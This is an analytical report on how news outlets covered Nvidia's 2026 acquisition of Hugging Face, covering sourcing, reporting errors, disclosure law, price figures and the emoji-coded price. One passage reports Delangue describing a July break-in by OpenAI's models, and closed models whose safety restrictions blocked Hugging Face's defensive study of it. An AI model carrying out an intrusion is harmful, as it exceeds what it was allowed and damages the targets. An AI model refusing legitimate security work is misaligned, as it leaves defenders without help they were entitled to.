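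- SiliconANGLE and TechRepublic credit The Information directly.
- tbreak, a technology site that writes for readers in the Gulf, credits The Information and Reuters for the agreement, and Business Insider for a detail about Microsoft.
- Nolan, The Next Web and TechSpot credit both The Information and Business Insider.
- TechRadar names only Business Insider, but its price is the one from The Information.
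- CNBC credits both outlets and also quotes a source of its own.

The thirteen articles are based on two original reports about the deal and a smaller third from CNBC, whose source confirmed only that the companies had discussed an acquisition. In *Nvidia agrees to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion*, the stock analysis service SentiSense counted "two independent reports" at the time. It described CNBC as only having carried The Information's story, and so missed CNBC's own source.

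The number of sources also depends on the claim. All three outlets with sources supported the claim that Nvidia had been discussing a purchase. Only The Information's single source supported the claim that Nvidia had agreed to one, though twelve of the thirteen articles lead back to that source. It was also the only source for the $12.9 billion price, which appears in all thirteen.

The Next Web, TechSpot, TechRadar and TechRepublic all reported that the price was about 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue. They got this ratio by dividing $12.9 billion by $150 million. Both numbers came from The Information, which had published the revenue figure earlier that week, according to Méndez, so the matching ratios don't independently confirm either number.

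### Errors made in repetition

tbreak made the most serious mistake about evidence when it wrote that The Information had reported the deal "with Reuters corroborating the figure", a claim it repeated in a closing Q&A. Méndez had only relayed The Information's report, so tbreak counted the same source twice. Its answer to whether the deal was confirmed began "Not officially", which could suggest that someone had confirmed it unofficially.

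The same article credits Business Insider with the news that Microsoft had met Hugging Face and was no longer in talks. AlternativeTo had published that claim without making clear where it came from.

Some outlets treated the purchase as complete. SiliconANGLE wrote that Nvidia "has reportedly bought" Hugging Face and that it had "clinched the deal", though it later described what an acquisition "would" do. tbreak opened with "Nvidia buys Hugging Face". Gizmodo ran the joking headline *Nvidia Reportedly Stops Flirting With Hugging Face and Just Buys It*. The article said the deal "may still crumble", but people who saw only the headline would not have known that.

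The oddest example is the web address of a Chronicle article. Chronicle's headline has Nvidia closing *in on* an acquisition, but the address contains the words "nvidia closes hugging face acquisition". This wording implies that the deal had already closed, when closing was still months away. Publishing software often removes short words such as "in" and "on" when it turns a headline into an address, and that is probably what happened here.

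Outlets that repeated Business Insider's warning that the talks could fall apart often did not attribute it to Business Insider. The News International credited The Information with news of the agreement and then added that "insiders say that the deal can fall apart even before signing". Readers would naturally assume that these were The Information's sources and that there were several, but Business Insider had cited one person. TechRepublic wrote that "reports indicate the agreement could still fall apart". Business Insider had given this warning about talks, while The Information had reported an agreement without the warning. TechRepublic's claim that the agreement itself could fall apart was a reasonable guess, but neither outlet had reported it, and TechRepublic did not present it as a guess.

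Gizmodo more openly combined the reports from The Information and Business Insider. It wrote that a sale at about $13 billion was "exactly what is now happening", according to insiders who had spoken to both outlets. Business Insider's source, however, had described talks with nothing signed. Later in the article, Gizmodo gave each outlet's price separately.

TechRepublic also made a small mistake about timing. It quoted Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, on the market for AI security tools from a CNBC interview "published Aug. 27", the day after the leak. CNBC's article of that date attributed the remark to a conversation "earlier this month". TechRepublic's readers might have thought that Delangue was talking to reporters just after the news broke and avoiding the subject of Nvidia.

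Fortune wrote that the companies "did respond" to requests for comment, which could also have misled readers. This was almost certainly a slip for "did not", because a reply would have been the most important news in the article, and CNBC, Reuters and AFP had all received no immediate answer. None of these outlets described the lack of an answer as "declined to comment".

### Which outlets handled the uncertainty well?

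TechSpot gave perhaps the clearest short account, though it had no new information. In three consecutive sentences, it reported The Information's claim and its single source, Business Insider's "less definitive" version, and the lack of confirmation from either company, so readers could see how little information there was.

Many people read only the top of an article, and Politis put the conflicting reports there. Its headline referred to a "Hugging Face Deal", and the summary directly below gave The Information's claim, then mentioned "a rival report" that talks were continuing. The first paragraph, however, opened by saying that Nvidia had agreed to the purchase.

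The Next Web also compared the two reports and ended by noting that it had "only" reports to go on. Its interpretation of Nvidia's silence was less well supported. It argued that Nvidia had been quick to deny inaccurate reports in the past but had not denied this one, and it gave no examples of those denials. Even if Nvidia does usually deny inaccurate reports, its silence could not show which report was right, because Nvidia was negotiating in both. At most, the silence was a reason to doubt that the whole story was false.

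Fortune was the only outlet of the eight in the table to say it could not independently verify the reports. That statement is more useful than a note that requests for comment went unanswered, because readers learn from it that the journalist had no other evidence. Nolan also included Business Insider's warning, though the article's phrase "successful conclusion" made the agreement sound more final than The Information had.

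CNBC did the most to check the story, by finding someone who confirmed the talks. It quoted that confirmation exactly and continued to credit The Information for the agreement and the price, which that person had not confirmed.

Outlets dropped some of this care when they shortened their own work. *What Hugging Face means for Nvidia* (Nusca, 2026), published in Fortune's technology newsletter on August 28, included a condensed version of Nolan's article. The headline was more cautious, stating that Nvidia "may acquire" Hugging Face, and "the deal would" became "a deal would". But the newsletter named neither The Information nor Business Insider, and it left out the warning that talks could fail and Fortune's statement that it could not verify the reports. Fortune updated the page on September 14, so some of the wording may not be original, although an editor revising it after the announcement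 would have had little reason to add "may".

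## Why did the deal stay unconfirmed until September 3?

Nvidia and Hugging Face did not sign a contract until September 2, and they announced the deal the next morning. The lack of a signed contract is probably the main reason they stayed silent for the week. US law generally lets a company say nothing while it negotiates a takeover, and Nvidia did not mention this one when it reported its quarterly results on August 26. Both companies declined to comment when Bloomberg asked about the talks around the start of September. Neither seems to have since explained why it stayed silent.

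### Nvidia's results on August 26

Nvidia released its results a few hours before The Information named it as the buyer. It filed its quarterly report (Form 10-Q) with the SEC at 4:36 p.m. Eastern Time, and its call with investors and analysts was due to begin at 5 p.m. The Information's article appeared just before 9:30 p.m.

The executives on the call very probably knew about the talks. Business Insider's source said that evening that the talks had taken place in recent weeks, and SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026) cited a CNBC report that they had begun a few weeks before the announcement.

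According to FactSet's transcript, *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), nobody mentioned Hugging Face on Nvidia's earnings call, although eight analysts asked questions and Business Insider had reported the possible sale of Hugging Face three days earlier. Nvidia's executives did not announce any planned acquisition.

Two of the questions came close to the subject of the deal. Timothy Arcuri of the bank UBS asked whether the rise of open models would be good or bad for Nvidia. Huang said in a long answer that nearly all open models run on Nvidia's hardware and that start-ups and large companies depend on them, but he did not mention Hugging Face, the site where developers find them. Vivek Arya of Bank of America asked whether "other equity or other investments" might still be ahead. Huang talked about the AI labs that Nvidia had already invested in, and Colette Kress, the chief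 financial officer, talked about supply commitments, but neither said whether more investments might follow.

This was not necessarily evasion. Arya had asked several things at once, mostly about Nvidia's spending on its customers and partners, and executives on these calls often answer only the part they find most interesting. Kress had also said earlier that Nvidia would return spare cash to shareholders "net of strategic uses", which could equally mean buying a company or investing in AI labs.

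The call was also Nvidia's last scheduled investor event for two weeks. Toshiya Hari, who runs investor relations, closed it by listing Huang's next appearances, and the first was a Goldman Sachs conference on September 10.

The 10-Q covers the three months to July 26 but also reports some later events. Nvidia (2026) described guarantees of up to $105 billion that it had given in August for a data center campus in Ohio, and memorandums of understanding (preliminary agreements) with several large investment firms that planned to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. It warned that "these and other preliminary arrangements may not lead to definitive agreements". "Other preliminary arrangements" could literally include an unsigned deal with Hugging Face, but the passage is about paying for data centers, so it is probably not a hint.

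Nvidia's results press release (2026) listed the same financing partnerships as "subject to definitive agreements". Nvidia was therefore willing to discuss a deal before the final contracts existed, at least when it and its partners had chosen to make the deal public. It did not mention Hugging Face in the release's highlights or anywhere in the 10-Q.

If the companies had signed a contract before 4:36 p.m., Nvidia might well have included it with the other August deals. The omission is only weak evidence that they hadn't, because Nvidia does not always give details of its acquisitions. Elsewhere in the 10-Q, it disclosed that it had "acquired a company" on May 15 and issued about $209 million in shares to key employees, but did not name the company there. Even if the companies hadn't signed by 4:36 p.m., they could have done so later that evening.

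### Bloomberg reports that there is still no final agreement

Bloomberg's story had appeared by Wednesday, September 2, the date of both the copy on OODA Loop and a page on PULSE, a site that tracks how quickly news spreads. PULSE had by then counted ten articles from nine outlets in three languages, so Bloomberg had probably published at least a few hours earlier, on September 1 or early on September 2.

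Bloomberg reported advanced talks on a deal that could come that week, at $12.9 billion plus a possible $1 billion retention program. But it wrote that "a final agreement hasn't been reached" and that the timing or details could still change.

This contradicts the plain meaning of The Information's report. Readers told that one company "has agreed to buy" another will assume the negotiations are over. Six or seven days later, Bloomberg's source still described the agreement as something that might happen.

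The two reports are easier to reconcile if The Information's source meant an agreement in principle. Bloomberg ruled out only a "final" agreement, and Techzine, relaying the story, replaced that word with "definitive". Both reports also gave the price as $12.9 billion, which suggests that the companies had more or less settled it by August 26 and spent the following week on other terms. The retention program may have been one of them, since Bloomberg's source said only that the deal "could" include it. But the same person may have spoken to both publications, which would make the matching price weaker evidence.

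In August, both companies mostly left reporters' questions unanswered. They later declined to comment to Bloomberg, which is legally much the same as not answering.

### What US law required

The main legal precedent on what a company may say during merger talks is *Basic Inc. v. Levinson*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1988. In 1977 and 1978, Basic publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks, although it had been talking to another company, Combustion Engineering. In December 1978, Basic's board approved an offer from Combustion. Shareholders who had sold after the first denial sued, arguing that Basic had misled them into selling too cheaply.

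They relied on Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main rule against securities fraud. It prohibits false or misleading statements about material facts, meaning facts that a reasonable investor would consider important. Basic argued that merger talks became material only once the two sides had agreed in principle on price and structure. The Court rejected that test and held that whether talks are material depends on how likely the deal is and how large it would be for the company, so even early talks can be material if the deal is big enough.

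The Court also noted that silence is not misleading unless the company has a separate duty to disclose, and that "no comment" generally counts as silence. Nvidia could therefore ignore questions about Hugging Face or decline to answer them. But if the talks were material, it could not falsely deny them, even without an agreement in principle.

Item 1.01 of Form 8-K requires a listed company to report a material definitive agreement outside its ordinary business within four business days of signing. The requirement does not cover talks or nonbinding agreements in principle. The SEC considered including nonbinding agreements when it expanded the form in 2004, but decided against it. Item 8.01 is optional and has no deadline. A company can use it to report any other event it considers important to shareholders.

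| | Before signing | After signing on September 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 10b-5, as applied in *Basic* | Nvidia could stay silent but could not falsely deny material talks | Nvidia still could not make misleading statements |
| Form 8-K, Item 1.01 | No report required | Report due by September 9, if the contract was material |
| Form 8-K, Item 8.01 | Optional | Optional |
| Hugging Face's own SEC filings | None required | None required |

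The deadline would have been September 9 rather than September 8 because Monday, September 7 was Labor Day and did not count as a business day. Nvidia announced the purchase on the first business day after signing. It had been equally quick in 2020, when it reported its contract to buy Arm the day after signing.

As a private company, Hugging Face had no such deadlines. It could confirm the talks or keep quiet, subject to whatever it had promised Nvidia. But the rules against fraud also apply to private companies' shares, so it could not have safely lied to investors while they were buying or selling its shares.

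It is less clear whether the purchase was material for Nvidia. The company had about 24.1 billion shares in August and had recently bought back stock at an average of about $202 a share, a price that would value the company at roughly $4.9 trillion. Hugging Face's price was about a quarter of 1% of that, or less than three weeks of profit at the rate of Nvidia's latest quarter. Morningstar's *Nvidia*, an analyst's note published after the announcement, called the deal "immaterial to Nvidia's future results".

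The purchase was large by other measures. Nvidia had spent $298 million in cash on acquisitions in the first half of its financial year, and Hugging Face would cost more than forty times as much. The legal test also covers more than the effect on profits. Morningstar thought the purchase would strengthen Nvidia's position among developers of open models, which some investors would consider important. Nvidia's lawyers could reasonably have argued either way.

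Regulation FD could also have affected the silence. It prevents a listed company from giving material information to selected investors or analysts without also making it public, so Nvidia could not have reassured a few large shareholders in private. Nvidia's 10-Q listed its corporate blog and Huang's account on X among the places where it may publish such information, so a blog post would have been enough to confirm the talks. Nvidia later announced the deal in a post by Huang on the same blog.

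Nasdaq, where Nvidia's shares trade, generally expects companies to publish material news promptly, but lets them delay while they can keep it confidential. If the news leaks, a company may have to make a public statement about the state of its negotiations. This Nasdaq rule is the main exception to the general principle that Nvidia could stay silent, but it applies only to material information. The deal's small size relative to Nvidia may be why the company did not make a statement.

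### Was Nvidia's silence a clue?

The Next Web argued that Nvidia would have denied a false report, and the argument has some logic. A company can safely deny a false report but risks a lawsuit if it denies a true one, so silence should be somewhat more common when a report is true.

How strongly Nvidia's silence suggested that the talks were real depends on how often the company denies false reports. Suppose a reader thought there was a 50% chance that the talks were real, and that Nvidia denies half of all false takeover reports and no true ones. Its silence would raise the chance to about 67%. If Nvidia never comments on takeover reports, the chance would stay at 50%. Without examples of earlier denials, readers couldn't tell which case was closer to the truth. By August 27, they also had better evidence that the talks were real from the three outlets with their own sources.

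The silence also couldn't show whether the companies had already reached an agreement. If nothing was signed, Nvidia could have truthfully said so. But people would then have asked whether it was negotiating, and the statement could have been misleading if it implied that there were no serious talks. Saying nothing was safer whether The Information or Business Insider was right.

As the week went on, the absence of a filing became stronger evidence that the companies had not signed a contract. If they had signed a material contract on August 26, Nvidia would have had to report it by the end of Tuesday, September 1. Jordan News had also relayed Business Insider's report that the companies had no signed agreement as of Wednesday evening, August 26. By the morning of September 2, an investor who had seen no announcement had good reason to think the contract was still unsigned, though Nvidia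 might have signed it and decided that the purchase was too small to report.

None of these rules prevented the companies from confirming the talks earlier if both had wanted to, as Nvidia had done with its preliminary financing deals. We can only guess why they didn't. Companies negotiating a takeover usually sign a confidentiality agreement, and these two probably did. Hugging Face also had more to lose if the talks failed. If it had confirmed a sale to a company whose investment it had recently refused, and the sale had then fallen through, it would have damaged its reputation for independence and received nothing in return.

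## What did the companies say when they confirmed the deal?

Nvidia confirmed the purchase in two documents on the morning of Thursday, September 3. Jensen Huang's post on the company blog, written mainly for developers, appeared at 7:59 a.m. Eastern Time. The Form 8-K, written for investors, reached the SEC at 8:03, before the US stock market opened. The post included the price and a list of promises, but left out when the companies had signed and that regulators could still stop the sale.

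Huang also joined a meeting of Hugging Face's whole staff that morning, then appeared on CNBC with Clément Delangue. Delangue said on air that the meeting had ended minutes earlier, according to Huxiu's *英伟达129亿美元收购Hugging Face，交易预计2027年完成* (2026), an abridged Chinese translation of the interview. The interviewer gave the price as $12.93 billion, a more exact figure than any in the August reports. The interview therefore probably took place after Huang's post went up, though Nvidia may have told CNBC the price in advance.

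### What Huang promised developers

Most of the post is about keeping Hugging Face open. Huang wrote that developers would go on choosing their own models, software frameworks, cloud companies and chips, and that the site would support open models "from every model builder". He said Nvidia's computing power "will not be required" to build on Hugging Face or to deploy models through it. He also noted that Nvidia has released more than 500 models and 250 datasets on the site, more than any other contributor.

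These promises bar Nvidia from forcing developers to use its chips, but it could still make those chips the easiest choice. Eric Hartford, who created the open model Dolphin, raised this worry in *Hugging Face goes from a ‘scrappy’ startup named after an emoji* (Forlini, 2026). He called Transformers, a software library that Hugging Face maintains, "the gatekeeper for model releases" and expected Nvidia's ownership to give Hugging Face a reason to favor Nvidia. The British technology site The Register, quoted by Huxiu, thought that better documentation or cheap computing time on Nvidia hardware would be enough to tilt the market. Huang didn't specify in his post how long the promises would last or how outsiders could enforce them.

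At least one later article overstated the pledge. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported in December that the site "would not prioritize Nvidia hardware over competing chips". Huang had not promised that much in the post, although Delangue may have said something similar since.

The promises also depended partly on Huang, who made them under his own name. When he left as chief executive on November 12, Le Monde Informatique's *Hugging Face défend l’IA open source après le départ de Jensen Huang* (2026) described uncertainty about Nvidia's strategy, because he had actively defended open models. Delangue responded by restating his own commitment to open models. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang eleven days later, and he returned to the job on December 1, according to EconoTimes.

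### What the filing added

The 8-K supplied the legal and financial details. secwatch.observer's *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (2026), an automatic summary from a site that tracks these filings, appeared about a minute after the filing. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face*, another short summary, matches it on the terms and dates the agreement to September 2. The same date appears in the name of the filing's main file, where companies usually put the date of the reported event.

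The table compares the post with the filing as these two sites summarized it.

| | Huang's post | Form 8-K |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the agreement | Not given | September 2 |
| Price | $12,930,300,000, as a single sum | About $11.9 billion, plus up to $1 billion to retain staff |
| Expected closing | Not given | First half of 2027 |
| Conditions | None mentioned | Regulatory approval and customary closing conditions |
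| Openness | Any model, framework, cloud or chip; Nvidia hardware not required | Platform stays open and supports other chipmakers |
| Risks | None mentioned | Government limits on open models |

The post gives the exact price, the size of the user base and an account of how the talks began. Neither summary of the filing includes these details. An 8-K rarely contains that kind of background.

Huang wrote as if the sale were certain to go through. His post said Hugging Face's team "will now bring" its expertise to Nvidia, and didn't mention that the deal might not be approved. The filing did make the sale conditional on approval, and in late October the US Justice Department was asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia control an important distribution point for AI models and use it to hurt rivals, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan,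 2026). Like the August stories, this one relied on unnamed sources, in this case two people cited by Reuters.

The filing also added a risk factor, which is a warning to investors about something that could harm the business. According to The Energy Mag, Nvidia noted that some groups were lobbying for stricter controls on open-source software and that many important open models come from China. New government restrictions on such models could damage both Hugging Face and Nvidia's own results. (The software that wrote secwatch.observer's summary runs on a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open models.)

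Huang presented the same subject very differently in the post. He mentioned an open letter he had recently coauthored on the importance of open models, and wrote that such models strengthen cybersecurity and help AI advance safely. The two documents are consistent, since a company can favor open models and still worry that governments will restrict them. But developers who read only the post would not have learned that Nvidia considered restrictions a real risk to the site.

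Nvidia reported the purchase under the form's optional Item 8.01 rather than Item 1.01, which has a deadline. This helps to explain the week of silence. Nvidia had apparently decided that the contract was too small to require a report, or at least did not want to concede that it was large enough. The lack of a filing by September 1 was therefore weaker evidence that the contract was unsigned than it seemed at the time. However, secwatch.observer's software gave the news a high "materiality" score of 0.95.

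The filing also lists Item 9.01, which is for exhibits. Companies often use this item only for the cover page's data file, so the listing doesn't mean that Nvidia published the contract.

### How the founders explained the sale

On CNBC, Huang let Delangue tell the story first. Delangue said that over the summer he and his colleagues had come to see that Hugging Face, and open AI in general, had reached a turning point and needed more resources and influence. They went to Huang and told him they wanted to make open-source AI much bigger, and he immediately agreed to do it with them. The deal followed within a few weeks.

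When asked what had happened over the summer, Delangue talked about the July break-in by OpenAI's models. According to *AI*, a newsletter post that quotes CNBC's English transcript (Parekh, 2026), Hugging Face had tried to study the attack with closed models, but their safety restrictions blocked the work, so it used an open model from a Chinese lab. "We couldn't defend ourselves with proprietary closed source APIs," Delangue said. (An API is the connection through which customers use a closed model.) He also mentioned that Anthropic was a few months from selling shares to the public, and described a choice between a world that rents AI from a few companies and one where everyone can own and build it.

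The break-in is a good argument for open models but a weaker one for selling the company, since Hugging Face had found and used an open model without Nvidia's help. Delangue's other reason, that the site needed money and scale to grow, explains the sale better. He told CNBC he wanted to go from 18 million AI builders to 100 million in the next few years, and told reporters later that day that Nvidia's support gave Hugging Face "more chances to get there faster".

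At that briefing, which Forlini attended, Delangue said that Hugging Face had always received "quite a lot of offers for acquisitions" and had turned them down. This time, he said, "the planets aligned", and the founders had become increasingly convinced that Nvidia was the right owner. He did not confirm that Nvidia had offered to invest $500 million in 2025, and warned that reporting on the company's fundraising could be "quite far from reality". His warning is a reason for some caution about the details of the refused offer, including the $7 billion valuation. But he did not deny that Nvidia had made an offer, and Forlini's account includes no correction from him.

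Thomas Wolf, the chief scientist, was more sentimental. He wrote on X that it had been "a wild ride", and that in 2016 the founders, "a tiny team of scrappy underdogs", had not expected the field to grow so much. According to Parekh, Wolf also said that the price had "nerdy" meanings. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, lists the hugging-face emoji as 1F917 in hexadecimal (base 16). In decimal that is 129303, the first six digits of $12,930,300,000. Somebody therefore chose the exact price as a joke, and The Information's $12.9 billion was either that price rounded or an earlier figure.

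The two chief executives briefly disagreed about how much to disclose. When CNBC asked whether Nvidia had set aside $1 billion to keep Hugging Face's employees, Huang said yes. In Huxiu's translation, Delangue then said that they would not comment further, and Huang replied that there was no need to avoid the question. The figure was probably already on the SEC's website by then. Delangue did say that all three founders and the entire staff would join Nvidia, and that Hugging Face would keep operating as an independent, neutral platform.

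### Did Hugging Face approach Nvidia or hold an auction?

On September 3, the companies said that Hugging Face had approached Nvidia directly. "I am honored that Clem came to me," Huang wrote in the post. He did not mention a bank or any other bidder, though Business Insider had reported in August that a bank was sounding out several possible buyers.

According to Huxiu, Huang told CNBC that he had at first hoped Hugging Face would stay independent, but that there were several bidders. He said other companies had already made offers by the time Delangue talked to him. This is the first on-the-record support for The Information's report that another suitor's interest came before the talks with Nvidia. Huxiu's account is a shortened Chinese translation of the English interview. It closely matches the parts of the English transcript that Parekh quotes, but those parts don't include the remarks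 about rivals. Huang may have said "interest" where the translation has something closer to "offers".

The two accounts are compatible. "Clem came to me" describes only how the conversation between Hugging Face and Nvidia started. A company that has hired a bank to call possible buyers can still have its chief executive call one of them personally, especially one that is already a shareholder and business partner. The dates are also consistent with both accounts. If the deal took "a few weeks" and the companies signed on September 2, Delangue probably approached Huang in early or mid-August, before the first leak on August 23.

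The accounts differ mainly in emphasis. Delangue described a decision about the future of open AI, while a bank that contacts several buyers is usually trying to get a good price. Both companies had reasons to prefer Delangue's version. Many of Hugging Face's users valued its independence and would rather hear that the founders had picked Nvidia than that Nvidia had outbid others. The Justice Department was already investigating how Nvidia treats competitors and customers, and Nvidia looks less like a company hunting for acquisitions if the seller approached it. These reasons may explain why Delangue's version leaves out the bank, but they don't make it false.

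Huang's remark about independence sounds convenient, but it is consistent with Nvidia reportedly asking for only a minority stake in 2025. He called $12.9 billion a reasonable price for getting the deal done when there were several bidders. When the interviewer asked whether he had paid it because he feared what another owner would do to open AI, Huang said no and cited the company's value and the importance of open models to Nvidia. But he had just said that the platform had to end up with a reliable owner, so that fear probably played at least a small part in his decision.

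In the parts of the interview that Huxiu translated, Huang did not name the other bidders or explain when the bank became involved.

### How the coverage changed

Journalists could now quote Nvidia. At 9:14 a.m., Semafor's *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for nearly $13 billion* opened with the words "has agreed to buy", as The Information's report had eight days earlier, but it cited Huang's post instead of one unnamed person. Eight minutes later, MLex, a news service that covers regulation, published *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for nearly $13bln* (2026), which was labeled "Official Statement" and reproduced the announcement in full.

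After the companies confirmed the deal, headlines stopped describing it as only reported. SiliconANGLE had written in August that Nvidia "reportedly acquires" Hugging Face, and now wrote that it "confirms" the acquisition. Fortune's August headline had ended with "reports", and its follow-up began with *It's official* (Nusca, 2026). "Confirms" could be slightly misleading, because Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face but not that it had signed anything by August 26. Its filing dates the contract to September 2.

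Some secondhand claims became firmer without new evidence. In August, SiliconANGLE wrote that "it's believed" Salesforce had expressed interest in a takeover. In its article on the announcement, it wrote that Salesforce "reportedly sought to buy the company" before Nvidia did. Huang's comments on CNBC make it more likely that somebody tried to buy Hugging Face before Nvidia, but they don't indicate that it was Salesforce.

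Not every outlet took the terms directly from the public filing. PYMNTS's *Nvidia to Buy Hugging Face for $12.9 Billion in Open-AI Push* (2026) relied on Reuters for the division of the money between investors and staff, but readers could now check that report against the filing.

Outlets also got the date of the agreement wrong. It was signed on Wednesday, September 2, but Nusca wrote that Nvidia "on Thursday agreed to acquire" Hugging Face, and Parekh that it "agreed on Thursday". Fortune updated Nusca's page on September 14, but it still gives the wrong day. The mistake probably comes from Huang's post, which gives only Thursday's date. Parekh also placed the CNBC interview on "the morning after", which is correct counting from Wednesday's signing but not from the Thursday in the same article.

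Some reports dated only the announcement, so their dates are correct no matter when the parties signed. Axios wrote that Nvidia "on Thursday announced" the purchase. *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal* (Taha, 2026), a Deutsche Welle article that drew on the news agencies AFP and AP, used nearly the same wording.

Semafor and Parekh both ranked the Hugging Face deal as Nvidia's second-largest acquisition, after a $20 billion agreement with the chip company Groq. But as Stan pointed out, Nvidia had licensed Groq's technology and hired its top executives without buying the company. If only purchases of whole companies count, Hugging Face would probably be Nvidia's largest acquisition.

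Once the sale was confirmed, writers turned to whether it should go ahead. The Register called on regulators to block it, comparing Nvidia to a carmaker buying both the main fuel distributor and the main training system for mechanics.

On December 4, 2026, EconoTimes reported that the deal was still pending and was expected to close in the first half of 2027 if regulators approved it.

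## Why did reported prices range from $11.9 billion to $14 billion?

Most of the gap comes from how reports counted up to $1 billion in Nvidia shares for Hugging Face employees who join Nvidia. Nvidia included the shares in its announced price of $12.93 billion. Bloomberg added them to that price and reported about $14 billion, while some summaries of Nvidia's SEC filing excluded them and gave $11.9 billion in their headlines.

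| Date | Source | Figure | What it covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 23 | Business Insider | $13 billion or more | What Hugging Face might fetch, with no bidder named |
| August 26 | Business Insider | Above $13 billion | The valuation in talks with Nvidia |
| August 26 | The Information | $12.9 billion | Not specified, but it matches the full price, including staff |
| By September 2 | Bloomberg | About $14 billion | $12.9 billion plus $1 billion for staff |
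| September 3 | Huang's post | $12,930,300,000 | The full price, including staff |
| September 3 | Nvidia's Form 8-K | About $11.9 billion, plus up to $1.0 billion | Shareholders, then the retention program |

### How the figures fit together

Subtracting $1 billion from the price in Huang's post leaves $11,930,300,000, which rounds to the $11.9 billion in the filing. If the shareholders were getting all $12.93 billion, Nvidia would have reported about $12.9 billion for them. Nvidia doesn't seem to have published this calculation, but it released the two documents four minutes apart, and this is the only simple way to reconcile them.

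Shareholders will receive cash and employees will receive equity, according to secwatch.observer. Employees who already own Hugging Face shares should get some of the cash as well. The words "up to" make $12.93 billion a maximum, and Nvidia may pay less than the price it announced if some employees don't join the company.

Bloomberg's higher total probably counted the retention package twice. In the article's opening, which OODA Loop reproduced, the one person who gave the $12.9 billion price said only that the deal "could include" the package. That is consistent with the filing if the price already included the package. The total of about $14 billion, attributed to several people, is correct only if the package was added to that price. Either those people misunderstood the terms, or Nvidia was still considering a more generous offer that it later reduced.

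Business Insider's figure of "above $13 billion" was also slightly high. The final price is $69.7 million, or about half a percent, below $13 billion. Its source may have been describing an earlier stage of the negotiations, or may also have included the staff money, which would bring the total to $13.9 billion.

After September 3, the figure in a headline depended mostly on which of Nvidia's documents the writer had used. Engadget's *NVIDIA is buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion* (Shanklin, 2026) gave Huang's figure. The Energy Mag and secwatch.observer summarized the filing and put $11.9 billion in their headlines. PYMNTS put $12.9 billion in its headline and explained in the article how that sum was divided between investors and staff.

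These last three counted the $1 billion only once, unlike Bloomberg. But The Energy Mag described the staff money as coming "beyond the purchase price", which is correct for a price of $11.9 billion. Someone who had seen $12.9 billion elsewhere could easily add the $1 billion to it and get $13.9 billion again.

### Why exactly $12,930,300,000?

Companies usually announce a large takeover at a rounded price, so the extra digits attracted attention. They come from the Unicode number of the hugging-face emoji, the company's logo. That number, U+1F917, is in hexadecimal, where F stands for 15. In decimal it is

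1 × 65,536 + 15 × 4,096 + 9 × 256 + 1 × 16 + 7 = 129,303.

Multiplying by 100,000 gives $12,930,300,000. Cook (2026), in *Hugging Face Easter Egg*, checked the match with a few lines of Python on the evening of the announcement. (An Easter egg, in software, is a hidden joke.)

The match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, because a thousand multiples of $100,000 round to $12.9 billion and only one of them matches the emoji. There is also evidence from inside Hugging Face that it was intentional. WinFuture's *Hugging-Face-Übernahme* (2026) reported that observers solved the puzzle after Thomas Wolf posted a hint on X, and linked to the post. The number in the post's address encodes when it went up, 8:38 a.m. Eastern Time on September 3, about 35 minutes after the filing. A Chinese article, 凤凰网's *英伟达收购Hugging Face的金额里，藏着两个彩蛋* (2026), also reported that Wolf gave the hint at the time of the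 announcement.

Journalists differed in how sure they were that the price was an allusion. Lausson (2026), in *12 930 300 000 dollars*, an article for the French site Numerama, wrote that there was nothing random about the figure. Two days later, heise online wrote in *WTF* (2026) only that it "could be" an allusion, which was more cautious than necessary because Wolf's hint was already public. It is still unclear who suggested the joke, or when in the negotiations.

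The joke was possible only because the price was already close to $12.9303 billion. Compart, which publishes an online directory of characters, dates the emoji to Unicode 8.0, released in June 2015, the year before the founders started the company. The emoji's number, 129,303, was therefore fixed, and the negotiators had to adjust the price to match it. If they would otherwise have settled on $12.9 billion, the joke cost Nvidia $30.3 million, or about 40 minutes of sales at the rate of its latest quarter. If they started from $13 billion, it saved Nvidia $69.7 million.

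According to 凤凰网, Wolf had hinted at references to both companies, not just Hugging Face. WinFuture reported that some people looking for the reference to Nvidia first read 93 as 1993, the year the company was founded, 12 as its IPO share price, and 03 as its three founders. WinFuture rejected these theories and read 129303 as a web color code, in which two hexadecimal digits each set the amount of red, green and blue. This code produces a green.

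This second match is much looser. In decimal, the code is 18 red, 147 green and 3 blue, each out of 255. Nvidia's brand green, usually given as 76B900, is 118 red, 185 green and 0 blue, so it is lighter and noticeably yellower. The emoji had already fixed all six digits, so nobody could choose a closer green. Most likely someone picked the number for the emoji and then noticed that it also made a green.

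Clément Delangue seems to have enjoyed the pairing too. In a post on X reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Nvidia's $12.93 Billion Hugging Face Deal Moves It Deep Into AI Software* (2026), he wrote the price out in full and added a yellow and a green heart. The hearts match the two companies' colors, but they don't show whether the color code was planned.

### How expensive was Hugging Face?

Journalists mostly showed how high the price was by comparing it with Hugging Face's 2023 valuation of $4.5 billion and its annual revenue of about $150 million. They normally used the full $12.9 billion. The table repeats the calculations with the shareholders' $11.9 billion, and adds an earlier revenue figure and the valuation from the investment that Hugging Face refused in 2025.

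| Compared with | At $12.9 billion | At $11.9 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 valuation, $4.5 billion | 2.9 times | 2.6 times |
| Refused 2025 offer, $7 billion | 1.8 times | 1.7 times |
| Annualized revenue, $150 million | 86 times | 79 times |
| Annualized revenue two months earlier, $100 million | 129 times | 119 times |

The $11.9 billion price is the fairer one to compare with the earlier $4.5 billion valuation, which was a value for the company's shares, because the retention money is not a payment for shares. The Next Web wrote in August that the valuation had "roughly tripled", and another of its articles, *Hugging Face built a $4.5 billion empire on free AI models*, set $4.5 billion against $12.9 billion in its headline. Without the retention money, the increase is closer to two and a half times than to three.

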